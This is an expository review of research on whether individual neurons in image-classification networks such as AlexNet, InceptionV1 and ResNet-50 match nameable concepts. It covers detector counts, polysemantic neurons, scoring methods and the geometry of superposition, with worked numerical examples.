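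The main weakness of this experiment is that the researchers judged the similarity by eye. They gave no score that could have shown whether neurons were somewhat better than random directions, or much better on average. They also acknowledged that this kind of analysis covers only some of the images and does not explain how the network behaves on the rest.

Looking only at the top images can make a random direction seem more coherent than it is. Suppose N1 responds to dogs, N2 to cars and N3 to buses, each with activations of up to 10, and every photograph activates only one of them. A direction with weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33 gives a reading of 5.6 for a dog that activates N1 at 7, while the strongest possible car gives only 5. If the collection contains ten such dogs, the top ten images will all show dogs. Further down the ranking, a car that activates N2 at 8 gives a reading of 4, more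 than the 3.2 from a dog that activates N1 at 4. The direction therefore mixes dogs with cars over the whole collection, even though its top images show only dogs.

### Counting concept detectors

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced visual judgement with a score. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers. The method treats each neuron as if its job were to outline a concept:

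1. Find the threshold that the neuron's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, over all images.
2. Enlarge the neuron's map to the size of the image and mark the pixels where it exceeds the threshold.
3. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels labelled with each concept.

The score for a neuron and a concept is the intersection over union (IoU), computed over all relevant images:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both regions}}{\text{pixels in at least one region}}$$

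If a neuron's region covers 100 pixels, the dogs cover 150, and the two share 50, the IoU is 50 / 200 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. They then count how many different concepts have a detector in the layer.

This cutoff is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their pixels. It is low partly because the marked region is small by design. If a concept fills 5% of the image area, a marked region that covers 0.5% and lies entirely inside the concept scores only 0.1. Bau and colleagues found that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. Still, a neuron can count as a dog detector even if most of its strongest activations fall outside dogs.

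They also had crowd workers check the labels. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, people had found an interpretable description for 194 of the 256 neurons. The workers accepted the automatic label for 71% of these neurons and a human-written label for 91%. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

Bau and colleagues used this score to repeat the comparison between neurons and random directions. They randomly rotated the axes of activation space for the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. Each new axis is a random mixture of all 256 neurons, and the axes remain perpendicular to one another. The rotation reduced the number of concepts with a detector by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. If any direction were as interpretable as a neuron, the rotated layer would have had detectors for about as many concepts, though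 perhaps different ones.

The rotation does not remove any information. If f(x) is the output of the layer and g is the rest of the network, the original network computes g(f(x)). A network that receives the rotated output r = Qf(x) can undo the rotation and compute g(Qᵀr), which gives the same scores. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the extended version of the study, also tested whether a network can learn from rotated activations. The researchers froze the lower layers of an AlexNet that classified 50.3% of scenes correctly and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones, so good classification does not require neurons that match nameable concepts.

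In the extended study, the researchers repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and detectors became rarer in both. They also explain why Szegedy and colleagues could have missed the difference. For the concept "head", the top images of one rotated direction looked highly consistent, but the direction's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single neuron's. This is the same problem as with the dogs and cars above.

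These results are strong evidence that neurons are more interpretable than random directions, at least in AlexNet. They do not show that neurons are the most interpretable directions, because random directions are a weak baseline. The count also depends on Broden's vocabulary, since a neuron that responds to an unlisted concept scores poorly. Because the method keeps only the best label for each neuron, it cannot show that a neuron responds only to that concept.

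The number of detectors also varies with how the network is built and trained. Widening the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons greatly increased the number of concepts with a detector, while accuracy stayed almost the same. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, added few more. An AlexNet trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values during training, had far fewer detectors than the standard version, though its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% against 50.0%).

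### Why the ReLU can make the axes special

In a purely linear network, rotating any layer and reversing the rotation in the next layer's weights would leave the output unchanged, so training would not favor the neuron axes. The ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron's pre-activation separately.

A small example shows what can go wrong when concepts do not line up with neurons. Let d be 1 if an image contains a dog and 0 if it does not, and let c do the same for a car. In an aligned layer, one neuron computes d and another computes c, and the ReLU leaves both unchanged. In a rotated layer, the neurons compute mixtures:

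$$n_1 = \frac{d + c}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad n_2 = \frac{d - c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Without a ReLU, the next layer can recover the dog signal as (n₁ + n₂)/√2 and the car signal as (n₁ − n₂)/√2. A ReLU interferes with this whenever n₂ is negative, because it replaces n₂ with zero.

| Image | n₁, n₂ before the ReLU | n₁, n₂ after the ReLU | Recovered dog signal | Recovered car signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog only | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
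| Car only | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.71, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dog and car | 1.41, 0 | 1.41, 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the readout, the photograph of the car now looks like half a dog and half a car. Changing the readout's weights does not help, because after the ReLU the image with both objects gives the same pattern as the image of the car, only twice as strong. Any weights that give a dog signal of 0 for the car alone therefore also give 0 for the dog and car together. Training can avoid such errors by giving each concept its own neuron. The rotation in Network Dissection caused no such errors because the network reversed it before applying another ReLU.

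The example also weakens an analogy that Szegedy and colleagues drew with word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. They noted that word vectors keep their meaning when the whole space is rotated, so single coordinates are unlikely to mean anything. A layer with ReLUs lacks this property because rotating the values before the ReLU changes the output.

Using ReLUs favours aligning concepts with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee it. The AlexNet with batch normalisation used ReLUs but had few detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. The harm from misalignment also depends on the images. If dogs and cars never appeared together, the two concepts could share neurons without harm, because n₂√2 would recover the dog signal perfectly and (n₁ − n₂)√2 would recover the car signal.

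### Comparing the best neuron with a learned combination

A more demanding test compares a neuron with the best direction one can find for the same concept. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) did this for an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the concepts in Broden. They tested segmentation (marking the pixels a concept covers) on the 682 concepts with suitable labels, and classification (deciding whether a concept appears anywhere in the image) on 1,189 concepts.

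For segmentation, they chose the neuron with the highest IoU on one set of images and measured its IoU on another. For the combination, they learned a weight w_k for each neuron k and computed at every position

$$M(x) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{k} w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[A_k(x) > T_k\big]\right)$$

The bracket equals 1 where the activation A_k exceeds the neuron's 0.5% threshold T_k, and 0 elsewhere. The function σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and a pixel counts as part of the concept if that number is above 0.5. For classification, they averaged each neuron's activation over the image and learned a weight for each average.

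On average, the combination did better than the single neuron in every layer. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which it did at least as well on images not used for fitting.

| Convolutional layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| First | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| Second | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| Third | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| Fourth | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| Fifth | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Even for simple concepts such as colours, combinations of neurons performed up to four times as well as single neurons. Combinations performed five or six times as well in networks that had learned without human labels, for example by predicting sounds from video frames, compared with two to four times as well in networks trained on labelled photographs. This suggests that training with labels concentrates concepts in fewer neurons.

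Fong and Vedaldi suggest that single neurons appear to catch up in the deeper layers of the segmentation column because some concepts were hard for the combination to learn. The concepts for which the combination lost either had very few training images, so that the learned weights fitted accidents of those images, or covered less than 1% of the picture on average, which makes them hard to learn from the coarse maps of the deeper layers. In classification, 103 of the 133 failures in the fifth layer involved concepts with at most 20 positive training images. The classification comparison is also biased in the combination's favor, because Fong and Vedaldi tested only the neuron with the largest weight in the full combination, and another neuron might have done better on its own.

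To find out how many neurons a concept needs, the researchers kept only the neurons with the largest weights and learned new weights for those. In the fifth layer, which has 256 neurons, segmentation was best with about 8 neurons for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification stopped improving at around 50 neurons for most types of concept, but at only about 15 for scenes. Most concepts were therefore spread over a minority of the layer's neurons, rather than held by one neuron or spread over all of them.

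A concept can be spread over several neurons and still match each of them better than it matches a random direction. Suppose the best direction for a concept has equal weights on m of the 256 neurons. Its cosine with each of these neurons is 1/√m (1 would be perfect alignment), which is 0.35 for 8 neurons and 0.25 for 16. Its cosine with a random direction typically has a magnitude of about 1/√256 ≈ 0.06, and the best of 256 random directions, such as the rotated axes, reaches about 0.18. A single neuron therefore aligns with the concept better than any rotated axis does if the concept is spread over fewer than about 30 neurons, and the learned direction aligns better than either. These numbers are only a rough guide because IoU is not a cosine, but they show how the results of Bau and colleagues and of Fong and Vedaldi can both be correct.

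The learned weights also tend to be larger for neurons that do well alone. In the fifth layer, a neuron's positive weight for a concept correlated significantly with its own IoU for 82% of the concepts, up from 47% in the first layer. So labelling the best neuron is often a reasonable first step in finding where a concept is represented.

The best single neuron for a concept can also fail badly. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'*, ranked images by how strongly they activated the best neuron for "train", and the first photograph of a train came 27th. The learned combination of neurons did better, but its top image was not convincing as a train either. For many images that contain the concept, the best neuron never exceeds its threshold, so its IoU for those images is zero.

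A weighted combination of neurons that detects a concept well shows only that the information is available in the layer. The weights are learned in a separate training process, and the network might never use that combination.

### How many neurons help to recognise an animal

In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) scored every neuron in a layer for a concept, including broad concepts such as "animal" that the network never saw as a label. They first used gradients to find the positions in the layer that matter most for images of the concept. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish activations at those positions from activations at others. Finally, they computed how much each neuron contributes to that classifier, using an adaptation of the Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides a team's result among its players by averaging how much each player adds to randomly chosen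 teams.

In slightly simplified form, the score of neuron d is

$$\phi_d = \underset{r}{\text{mean}}\ \left|\ \underset{S}{\text{mean}}\ \big[L(S \cup d) - L(S)\big]\ \right|$$

where r is one position in one image, S is a random set of other neurons, and L(S) is the classifier's output when only the neurons in S keep their real activations and the rest receive random ones.

In a layer of 768 neurons in Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, 711 neurons had a score above zero for "animal", 615 for "person" and 387 for "plant". The count for "animal" is weak evidence that nearly every neuron takes part in recognising animals, because the formula takes absolute values, so random errors do not cancel out between positions. For example, a neuron unrelated to animals might, by chance, raise the classifier's output by 0.01 at half of the positions and lower it by 0.01 at the other half.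 Its average effect would be zero, but its score would be 0.01. Ordinary Shapley values can be negative, and they add up to the total result, which these scores generally do not.

The absolute value also hides the direction of an effect. In VGG-19, one neuron scored highly for both "bird" and "car". Its activation maps showed it was active on birds' heads and inactive on car wheels. A high score for "car" therefore does not necessarily mean that cars activate the neuron.

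The scores describe the added classifier rather than Inception v3, so a neuron could help this classifier recognise animals without affecting the network's own predictions. Of the 711 neurons, Wang and colleagues consider those with scores near zero irrelevant to the concept, and they usually examine only the ten with the highest scores.

Their localisation test is more informative about how widely the animal signal is spread. They trained "animal" classifiers on some of the neurons in a layer and used them to locate birds in photographs. A predicted box counted as correct if its IoU with the true box was above 0.5. Each cell lists the accuracy with the highest-scoring neurons, followed by the accuracy with the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

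| Share of neurons used | VGG-16 (512 neurons) | ResNet-50 (1,024 neurons) | Inception v3 (768 neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.6% / 56.2% | 60.2% / 4.7% | 49.0% / 14.2% |
| 20% | 65.2% / 58.4% | 67.1% / 35.9% | 55.8% / 34.2% |
| 40% | 61.3% / 60.5% | 77.3% / 68.6% | 52.8% / 48.1% |
| 80% | 64.8% / 61.5% | 80.2% / 76.5% | 56.2% / 53.0% |

In Inception v3, the top 10% of neurons, about 77, came within about seven percentage points of the accuracy achieved with 80%. This fits better with a signal concentrated in a small part of the layer than with one that depends on 711 neurons. In ResNet-50, accuracy kept rising as more neurons were added, which suggests a wider spread. In VGG-16, even a random 10% of neurons did fairly well and adding more helped little, which means many different groups of neurons must carry much of the same information. Wang and colleagues conclude that neurons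 work more independently in VGG-16 and more collaboratively in the other two networks. The test covers only one concept and one layer per network, but it shows that an answer for one architecture may not hold for another.

### Neurons that match many concepts

A neuron's label is unreliable if the neuron also represents other concepts, even if it represents the labeled one well. Fong and Vedaldi counted how many concepts each neuron was the best one for. AlexNet's first layer has 64 neurons, so dividing the 682 segmentation concepts evenly would give each neuron about 11, but around 15% of the neurons were the best for at least 20. For classification, an even division would give each neuron about 19 concepts, but around 15% were the best for at least 30. In most layers, a substantial share of neurons was not the best for any concept.

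These counts overstate how much concepts share neurons, because the best neuron for a concept may still match it poorly. One neuron in the first layer was the best match for 25 concepts, including aquarium, swimming pool, pool table and sea. For only seven of them did its IoU exceed 0.04, the cutoff that Bau and colleagues used, and for "wave" it was zero to four decimal places. A filter in the first layer covers only a small patch of the image, so it cannot detect an aquarium. It probably responds to a colour that many of these things share.

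A stricter count gives clearer evidence. In the fifth layer, 13 of the 256 neurons had an IoU above 0.15 for at least two concepts, both on the images used to select them and on new ones. Many of these concepts are related. One neuron matched horses, sheep and cows with IoUs of 0.20 to 0.21, and Fong and Vedaldi suggest that it detects the torso of a grazing animal, which Broden has no label for. Similarly, the neuron with the highest HINT score for "animal" in VGG-19 also had the highest scores for the narrower concepts "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore". Other cases are harder to explain as one concept. One of the 13 neurons matched five concepts: bicycles, steering wheels, labyrinths, paisley patterns and swirly textures. Fong and Vedaldi think that it responds to circular, swirling patterns. If so, it has a consistent meaning close to "swirly", but "labyrinth" has the highest IoU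 of the five labels.

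## Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts

A polysemantic neuron responds to several concepts that have nothing relevant in common, such as digital clocks and cauliflowers, so no single word describes what it responds to. A neuron that responds to different objects that contain swirls is not polysemantic, because the label "swirls" covers them all.

### Documented cases

The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They generated images to activate the neuron as strongly as possible and saw cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. They concluded from this that the neuron is not responding to a subtle feature that cats and cars share.

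In ResNet-50, several neurons in the last layer before the classifier respond to more unusual combinations of concepts. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three of them, taken from *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024). *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) adds neuron 1660.

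| Network | Neuron | Responds to |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | 4e:55 | cat faces, cat legs, fronts of cars |
| ResNet-50 | 696 | hedge mazes, toy terriers |
| ResNet-50 | 1506 | clock faces, tall ground-walking birds, combination locks |
| ResNet-50 | 1660 | digital clocks, cauliflowers |
| ResNet-50 | 1929 | lipstick, wild boars |

Neuron 1506 in this list may detect two concepts rather than three, because clock faces and combination locks both have a round dial with marks around the rim.

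Other neurons respond to images that look very different but depict the same concept. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) calls these neurons multifaceted. In the paper's version of AlexNet, the output neuron for "grocery store" responds to rows of fruit, to a scene with a cashier and to a shopfront seen from the car park. Training produces this range of responses because all these photographs have the same label.

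A neuron in AlexNet's first fully connected layer was harder to classify. The image that Nguyen and colleagues generated for it looked like a blend of a turtle and a scuba diver, and the 15 photographs that activated it most included turtles, divers, whales and sharks. The neuron could combine these four concepts, or it could detect "something underwater". The researchers used two further methods to find which parts of the images activated such neurons, but the results were inconclusive.

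Some neurons look polysemantic until someone finds the right description. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by a family of InceptionV1 neurons that turned out to detect fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, found a ResNet-50 neuron that helps to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a white, mop-like coat. The two classes are unrelated in meaning, but the neuron responds to the texture they share.

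### Separating several concepts from one broad one

The simplest test is to group the images that activate a neuron most. Nguyen and colleagues took the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that most activated a hidden neuron. They represented each image by the activations in that neuron's layer, compressed these to two dimensions, and divided the resulting points into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 images nearest the centre and used the average as the starting point for a generated image.

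This procedure shows what kinds of images activate a neuron, but not how many concepts the neuron responds to, because the researchers chose the number of clusters by hand. The procedure also divides the images for "bell pepper" into ten clusters, including single red peppers, yellow peppers and green peppers on the plant. The distance between clusters is more informative than their number.

Dreyer and colleagues turn this distance into a score. They use a separate vision model to convert each top image into a list of numbers, divide the lists into two clusters, and add up the lists in each. If the two sums are v₁ and v₂, the score is

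$$\text{polysemanticity} = 1 - \cos(v_1, v_2)$$

A neuron whose two clusters both show dogs might have a cosine of 0.9 and a score of 0.1, whereas one whose clusters show clocks and cauliflowers might have a cosine of 0.2 and a score of 0.8. To check the score, Dreyer and colleagues showed paid participants the 20 image patches that most activated a neuron and asked if they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none. In some tasks they secretly mixed patches from two neurons with clear meanings, which let them exclude participants who were guessing. Across their user studies, the computed measures correlated above 0.74 with people's judgements, which supports using the score to measure how varied the images look to people. However, people can overlook a property that the images share, as with the neurons for fine and smooth detail.

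Another approach is to look at what activates the neuron. If clocks and cauliflowers activate it through a shared texture, they should do so through the same neurons in the previous layer. Hesse and colleagues measure how much each of these earlier neurons contributes by multiplying gradient by activation and summing over all positions. They average the contributions over the images of each class, which gives each class a list with one number per earlier neuron. They call the neuron polysemantic for two classes if the cosine similarity between the two lists is below 0.5.

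Suppose three earlier neurons respond to bright bars, pale blobs and green leaves. If their contributions are (3, 1, 0) for clocks and (0, 1, 3) for cauliflowers, the cosine between the two lists is 0.1, which suggests two separate concepts. If the lists are (3, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0) for two breeds of dog, the cosine is about 0.89, which suggests one shared concept.

The cosine for neuron 1660 was 0.47, just below the threshold of 0.5. Hesse and colleagues chose this threshold by hand, after checking that almost all pairs of classes below it were far apart in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They found further support by dividing the neuron's incoming connections between two new neurons. One then responded mainly to clocks and the other mainly to cauliflowers.

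The test can still label a neuron polysemantic when it responds to only one concept. For example, red and green peppers may activate a pepper neuron through different colour detectors, which would produce a low cosine. The test also misses some polysemantic neurons because it considers only those that matter to the scores of at least two classes. To qualify for a class, a neuron must supply more than 3% of the score's total attribution in more than 75% of the training images. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, 3% is about 60 times the average share. A neuron that responds strongly to cauliflowers but has little effect on their score would not qualify for that class.

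Researchers can test directly what causes a neuron's activation by altering the image and measuring the neuron again. Clustering and tracing connections don't provide this direct test because they leave the image unchanged. Olah and colleagues tested InceptionV1 neurons that appear to detect curves, using artificial images with different curvatures, orientations and backgrounds. The neurons responded to curves near the expected orientation and only weakly, if at all, to straight lines or sharp corners. They also found no obvious second cause in the weights leading into the neurons. They concede that these checks cannot rule out another stimulus that is rare or activates the neurons weakly.

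The same method could test whether a neuron responds to two unrelated concepts or to one feature they share. An experimenter could paste a cat's face, a car front, and other shiny or symmetrical objects, one at a time, into the same neutral photograph. If only the cat's face and the car front activate the neuron, shared shine or symmetry is an unlikely explanation.

### The Polysemanticity Index

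Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, combine clustering, class labels and text descriptions in a single score for each neuron. They tested the score on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller collection with 200 classes.

1. Find the 50 positions, over all images, where the neuron's activation is highest, and cut out the patch of image around each.
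2. Convert each patch into a list of 512 numbers with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space.
3. Divide the patches into two, three, four and five clusters, and keep the division with the best separation.
4. Measure how closely the clusters correspond to the class labels of the images.
5. Measure how clearly a text description fits each cluster.
6. Compare each of the three results with what chance would produce, and multiply them.

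The geometric part uses the silhouette, a standard measure of separation. If a is a patch's average distance to its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster, then

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A patch with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 has a silhouette of 0.6. The score S is the average silhouette over all 50 patches.

The categorical part, Q, is the normalised mutual information between clusters and classes, which is twice the information they share divided by the sum of their entropies. If 25 patches show clocks, 25 show cauliflowers, and the clusters separate them perfectly, Q is 1. But Q can also be high for a neuron that responds to one broad concept. Suppose the 50 patches show ten breeds of dog, five patches each, and the clusters divide them into two groups of five breeds. The shared information is 1 bit and the entropies are 1 and 3.32 bits, so Q = 2 / 4.32 ≈ 0.46,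 even though every patch shows a dog.

To calculate D, the semantic part, Gupta and Kumar wrote 1,602 text descriptions by inserting 267 class names and general concepts into six sentence templates. They compare each cluster's average with every description and take the difference between the best and second-best match. D is the average of these differences. They interpret a high D as a sign that the clusters represent distinct concepts, but the formula never compares one cluster's description with another's, so two clusters that both match "dog" very clearly would also give a high D.

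To allow for chance, Gupta and Kumar recompute each score 20 times on randomised data, which gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Each score X becomes

$$\hat{X} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A result at chance level becomes 0.5 and a very strong one approaches 1. The Polysemanticity Index is the product

$$\text{PSI} = \hat{S}\cdot\hat{Q}\cdot\hat{D}$$

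so a neuron at chance level on all three parts has an index of 0.125. Gupta and Kumar compare the multiplication to a logical AND, which would require all three parts to be high. In fact a neuron at chance level on one part and near 1 on the other two still has an index of about 0.5, four times the chance level.

The randomisation for S has a more serious problem. Gupta and Kumar rotate the 50 lists of numbers at random, but rotation preserves every distance, as they note, and the silhouette depends only on distances. The rotated data should therefore have the same silhouette as the original, apart from small differences between runs of the clustering algorithm. Yet they report that Ŝ alone separates real neurons from randomised ones perfectly, which is hard to explain if they used the procedure they describe. For the full index, their table gives a 98.7% chance that a real neuron from the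 last stage of the network scores higher than a randomised one, while the text gives 59.9%, presumably a misprint.

The median neuron in the last stage of ResNet-50 had a higher index than three quarters of the neurons in the stage before it. High-scoring neurons in the earlier stage responded to textures and simple patterns, such as fur or latticework, while those in the last stage responded to dog faces, car wheels and bird wings. Gupta and Kumar conclude that deeper layers are more polysemantic. But Q and D depend on class labels and names, which fit whole objects better than textures, so part of the increase may be only because patches in the last stage are easier to name.

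They then tested ten high-scoring neurons from the last stage by replacing the patch that activated each neuron most. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's usual range. When they inserted such a patch elsewhere in the image, the activation at the original position hardly changed. A patch from an unrelated neuron or from the neuron's other cluster lowered the activation.

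The last of these results fits poorly with a neuron that detects two concepts. Patches from both clusters are among the 50 that activate the neuron most, so either kind should activate it strongly. A patch from the other cluster may activate it less because it does not match its new surroundings. The experiment shows that the inserted patches affect the neuron, but not that each cluster activates it independently.

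The ranking of neurons is also unstable. Using 40 patches per neuron instead of 50 gave a ranking that correlated only about 0.42 with the original. With a different text model, the correlation between the old and new values of D was 0.21.

### How common polysemantic neurons are

Olah and colleagues write that networks "often" contain polysemantic neurons but don't give a number. The available counts for AlexNet measure different things. The first row of the table covers every layer, and the other rows cover the last convolutional layer.

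| Source | Neurons counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | One theme fits more than 75% of the top 60 images | about 60% |
| Bau and colleagues | People found an interpretable description | 76% |
| *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* | At least 80% of viewers saw a common object in generated images | 4.3% |
| Fong and Vedaldi | IoU above 0.15 for at least two concepts | 5% |

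The first row comes from *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014). Zhou, Khosla and colleagues studied one AlexNet trained on scenes and one trained on ImageNet. They showed crowd workers the 60 images that most activated a neuron, cropped to the relevant region. The workers named a common theme in their own words, which could be anything from "blue" or "vertical lines" to "kitchen", and marked the images that did not fit.

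The remaining 40% of neurons are not necessarily polysemantic. Some may have no theme, and others may detect a property that the workers could not name. The other 60% are not all limited to one concept either, since a neuron passes even if 14 of its 60 images show something else.

The 4.3% figure is much lower largely because the question was stricter. The volunteers had to say whether the generated images shared a concrete object, animal or place, and to answer "no" if they shared only a colour, shape or texture. A neuron with the single clear meaning "striped" would count as interpretable for Zhou and colleagues but not in this experiment.

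The choice of selectivity measure can make an even larger difference. In AlexNet's second fully connected layer, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* reports that 14 of 2,239 neurons had more than 90% of their top 60 images in one class. For 1,487 of them, a common index of class selectivity was above 0.9. If μ_A is the neuron's average activation for its preferred class and μ_rest its average for all other images, the index is

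$$\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

This index can be close to its maximum of 1 even for a polysemantic neuron. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 10 for clocks, 10 for cauliflowers and 0 for the other 998 ImageNet classes. If all classes are the same size, the average over everything except clocks is about 0.01, and the index is 0.998. Yet clocks might make up only half of the neuron's top images.

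Only Fong and Vedaldi's figure is a count of neurons that match more than one concept, and it depends on their list of concepts. It includes their grazing-animal neuron, which may detect only one thing, and it would leave out a neuron for clocks and cauliflowers if the list lacked either. Lowering the IoU threshold would add weaker second matches, but also more accidental ones.

Counts of polysemantic neurons from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Hesse and colleagues applied their test to the last layer of ResNet-50 before the classifier but do not say how many neurons it identified. Gupta and Kumar scored all 2,048 neurons in the last stage of the same network but set no cutoff for calling a neuron polysemantic. They also acknowledge that a method based on the strongest activations may miss concepts that activate a neuron only moderately.

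### Larger and newer networks

Dreyer and colleagues made the broadest comparison between networks, examining the last layer before the classifier in several networks trained on ImageNet. They report average scores rather than numbers of polysemantic neurons. The neurons of ResNet-18, a small network with narrow layers, were more polysemantic than those of larger ResNets. Larger networks had more redundancy, with several neurons responding to similar concepts. The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because these networks also differ in depth and accuracy.

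A comparison between two versions of ResNet-50 comes closer to isolating the effect of training. The newer version, which was trained for longer and was more accurate, had neurons with clearer meanings. It recognised the Komondor with a neuron specific to that dog breed, whereas the older version used the same neuron for Komondors and mops. Clearer neurons are not necessarily less polysemantic in the strict sense, since the neuron in the older version already had one consistent meaning.

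Newer designs do not always have clearer neurons. Vision transformers, which largely replaced convolution with a mechanism that relates distant parts of an image, had neurons with less consistent top images than the ResNets. Part of this gap may come from how the images were cropped. Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the region that mattered to the neuron, but the technique they used for convolutional networks was not available for transformers, so they approximated it with enlarged activation maps. A less accurate crop would leave in more background and make a neuron's images look more varied than they are.

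## Why concepts become entangled, and whether they must

A neuron might respond to both clocks and cauliflowers because its layer has too few neurons for each concept to have its own. It might also do so by accident, even in a layer with enough neurons. Only a shortage could make entanglement inevitable, because it affects every network of the same size, whereas an accident may not recur in another training run.

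### How strong the claims are

In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) argue that information about a concept "could be scattered throughout the network" because training rewards a classifier for correct predictions and does not require a concept to stay in one place. Rudin and colleagues rely on similar reasoning when they call disentanglement "not guaranteed". Their example of a neuron that responds to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings shows that unrelated concepts can share a neuron, but not that they must.

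In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues call polysemantic neurons "inevitable" only when a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. They present the idea that real networks do this as a hypothesis. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) also describes a trade-off between concepts when neurons are limited, and adds that polysemantic neurons have other causes.

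### Counting concepts and neurons

If a layer represents 257 concepts with 256 neurons, at least one neuron must respond to two of them, because every concept has to change the activation of some neuron. If each concept also has its own direction, at least two of the 257 directions are not perpendicular. But 255 of the neurons could respond to one concept each, and only the last to two. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that having more concepts than neurons guarantees that some pair of directions overlaps, but not that every concept overlaps with another.

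The Welch bound, a classical result in geometry, states how much overlap the count forces. For d directions of length 1 in a layer of m neurons, with d greater than m, the largest cosine between any two of them, ignoring its sign, is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m\,(d-1)}}$$

For the 1,197 concepts in Broden and the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, this gives 0.055, or an angle of about 87 degrees. Training may produce far larger overlaps, but the shortage of neurons does not require them. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of almost perpendicular directions a layer can hold grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

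Small overlaps matter when many concepts are present at once. If the overlaps are typically 0.055 and their signs are random, ten other concepts in an image disturb the reading of one concept by about √10 × 0.055 ≈ 0.18 of its strength. With 200 other concepts, the disturbance is about 0.78. The disturbance therefore depends on how many of a layer's concepts are present in a single image, as well as on how many the layer represents in total.

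It is also hard to establish that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. A network can ignore most of the world's visual concepts, so the fact that there are more than 256 of them doesn't show that a layer of 256 neurons represents more than 256. Fong and Vedaldi read 1,189 concepts from 256 neurons, with varying success, but some of those readings may be mixtures of others. For example, a reading for "bedroom" could be the sum of the readings for "bed" and "lamp", which would not require a new dimension.

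Counting concepts also requires defining them. Elhage and colleagues, who call concepts in the network "features", consider several definitions. They favour defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, though they admit that this is slightly circular. This definition also makes the premise hard to check in a given network, because the test involves a different, larger one.

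### Three concepts in two dimensions

Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition in which the concepts' directions overlap but a single decoder can still recover each concept's value to within a stated error. A layer that mixes concepts beyond recovery has lost them, so it does not meet this definition.

A layer with two neurons can store three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. For example, a dog could give the activations (1, 0), a car (−0.5, 0.87) and a bus (−0.5, −0.87). The cosine between any two of these directions is −0.5. A decoder projects the activations onto each direction and applies a ReLU to the result.

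| In the image | Readings for dog, car, bus | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| dog and car | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| dog, car and bus | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one concept is present, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes all of it. When two are present, the decoder outputs the correct two at half their strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel out and the layer gives the same activations as for an empty image, so no decoder could recover them.

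This arrangement is worthwhile if the concepts rarely occur together. Suppose that each is present in a fraction p of images, independently of the others, and that the cost is the sum of the squared errors. A layer that gives the dog and the car a neuron each can only guess the bus. Its best guess is p, which costs p(1 − p) on average. The triangle makes no error with one concept, an error of 0.5 with two and an error of 3 with all three, so its average cost is

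$$3p^2(1-p)\times 0.5 + p^3\times 3 = 1.5\,p^2 + 1.5\,p^3$$
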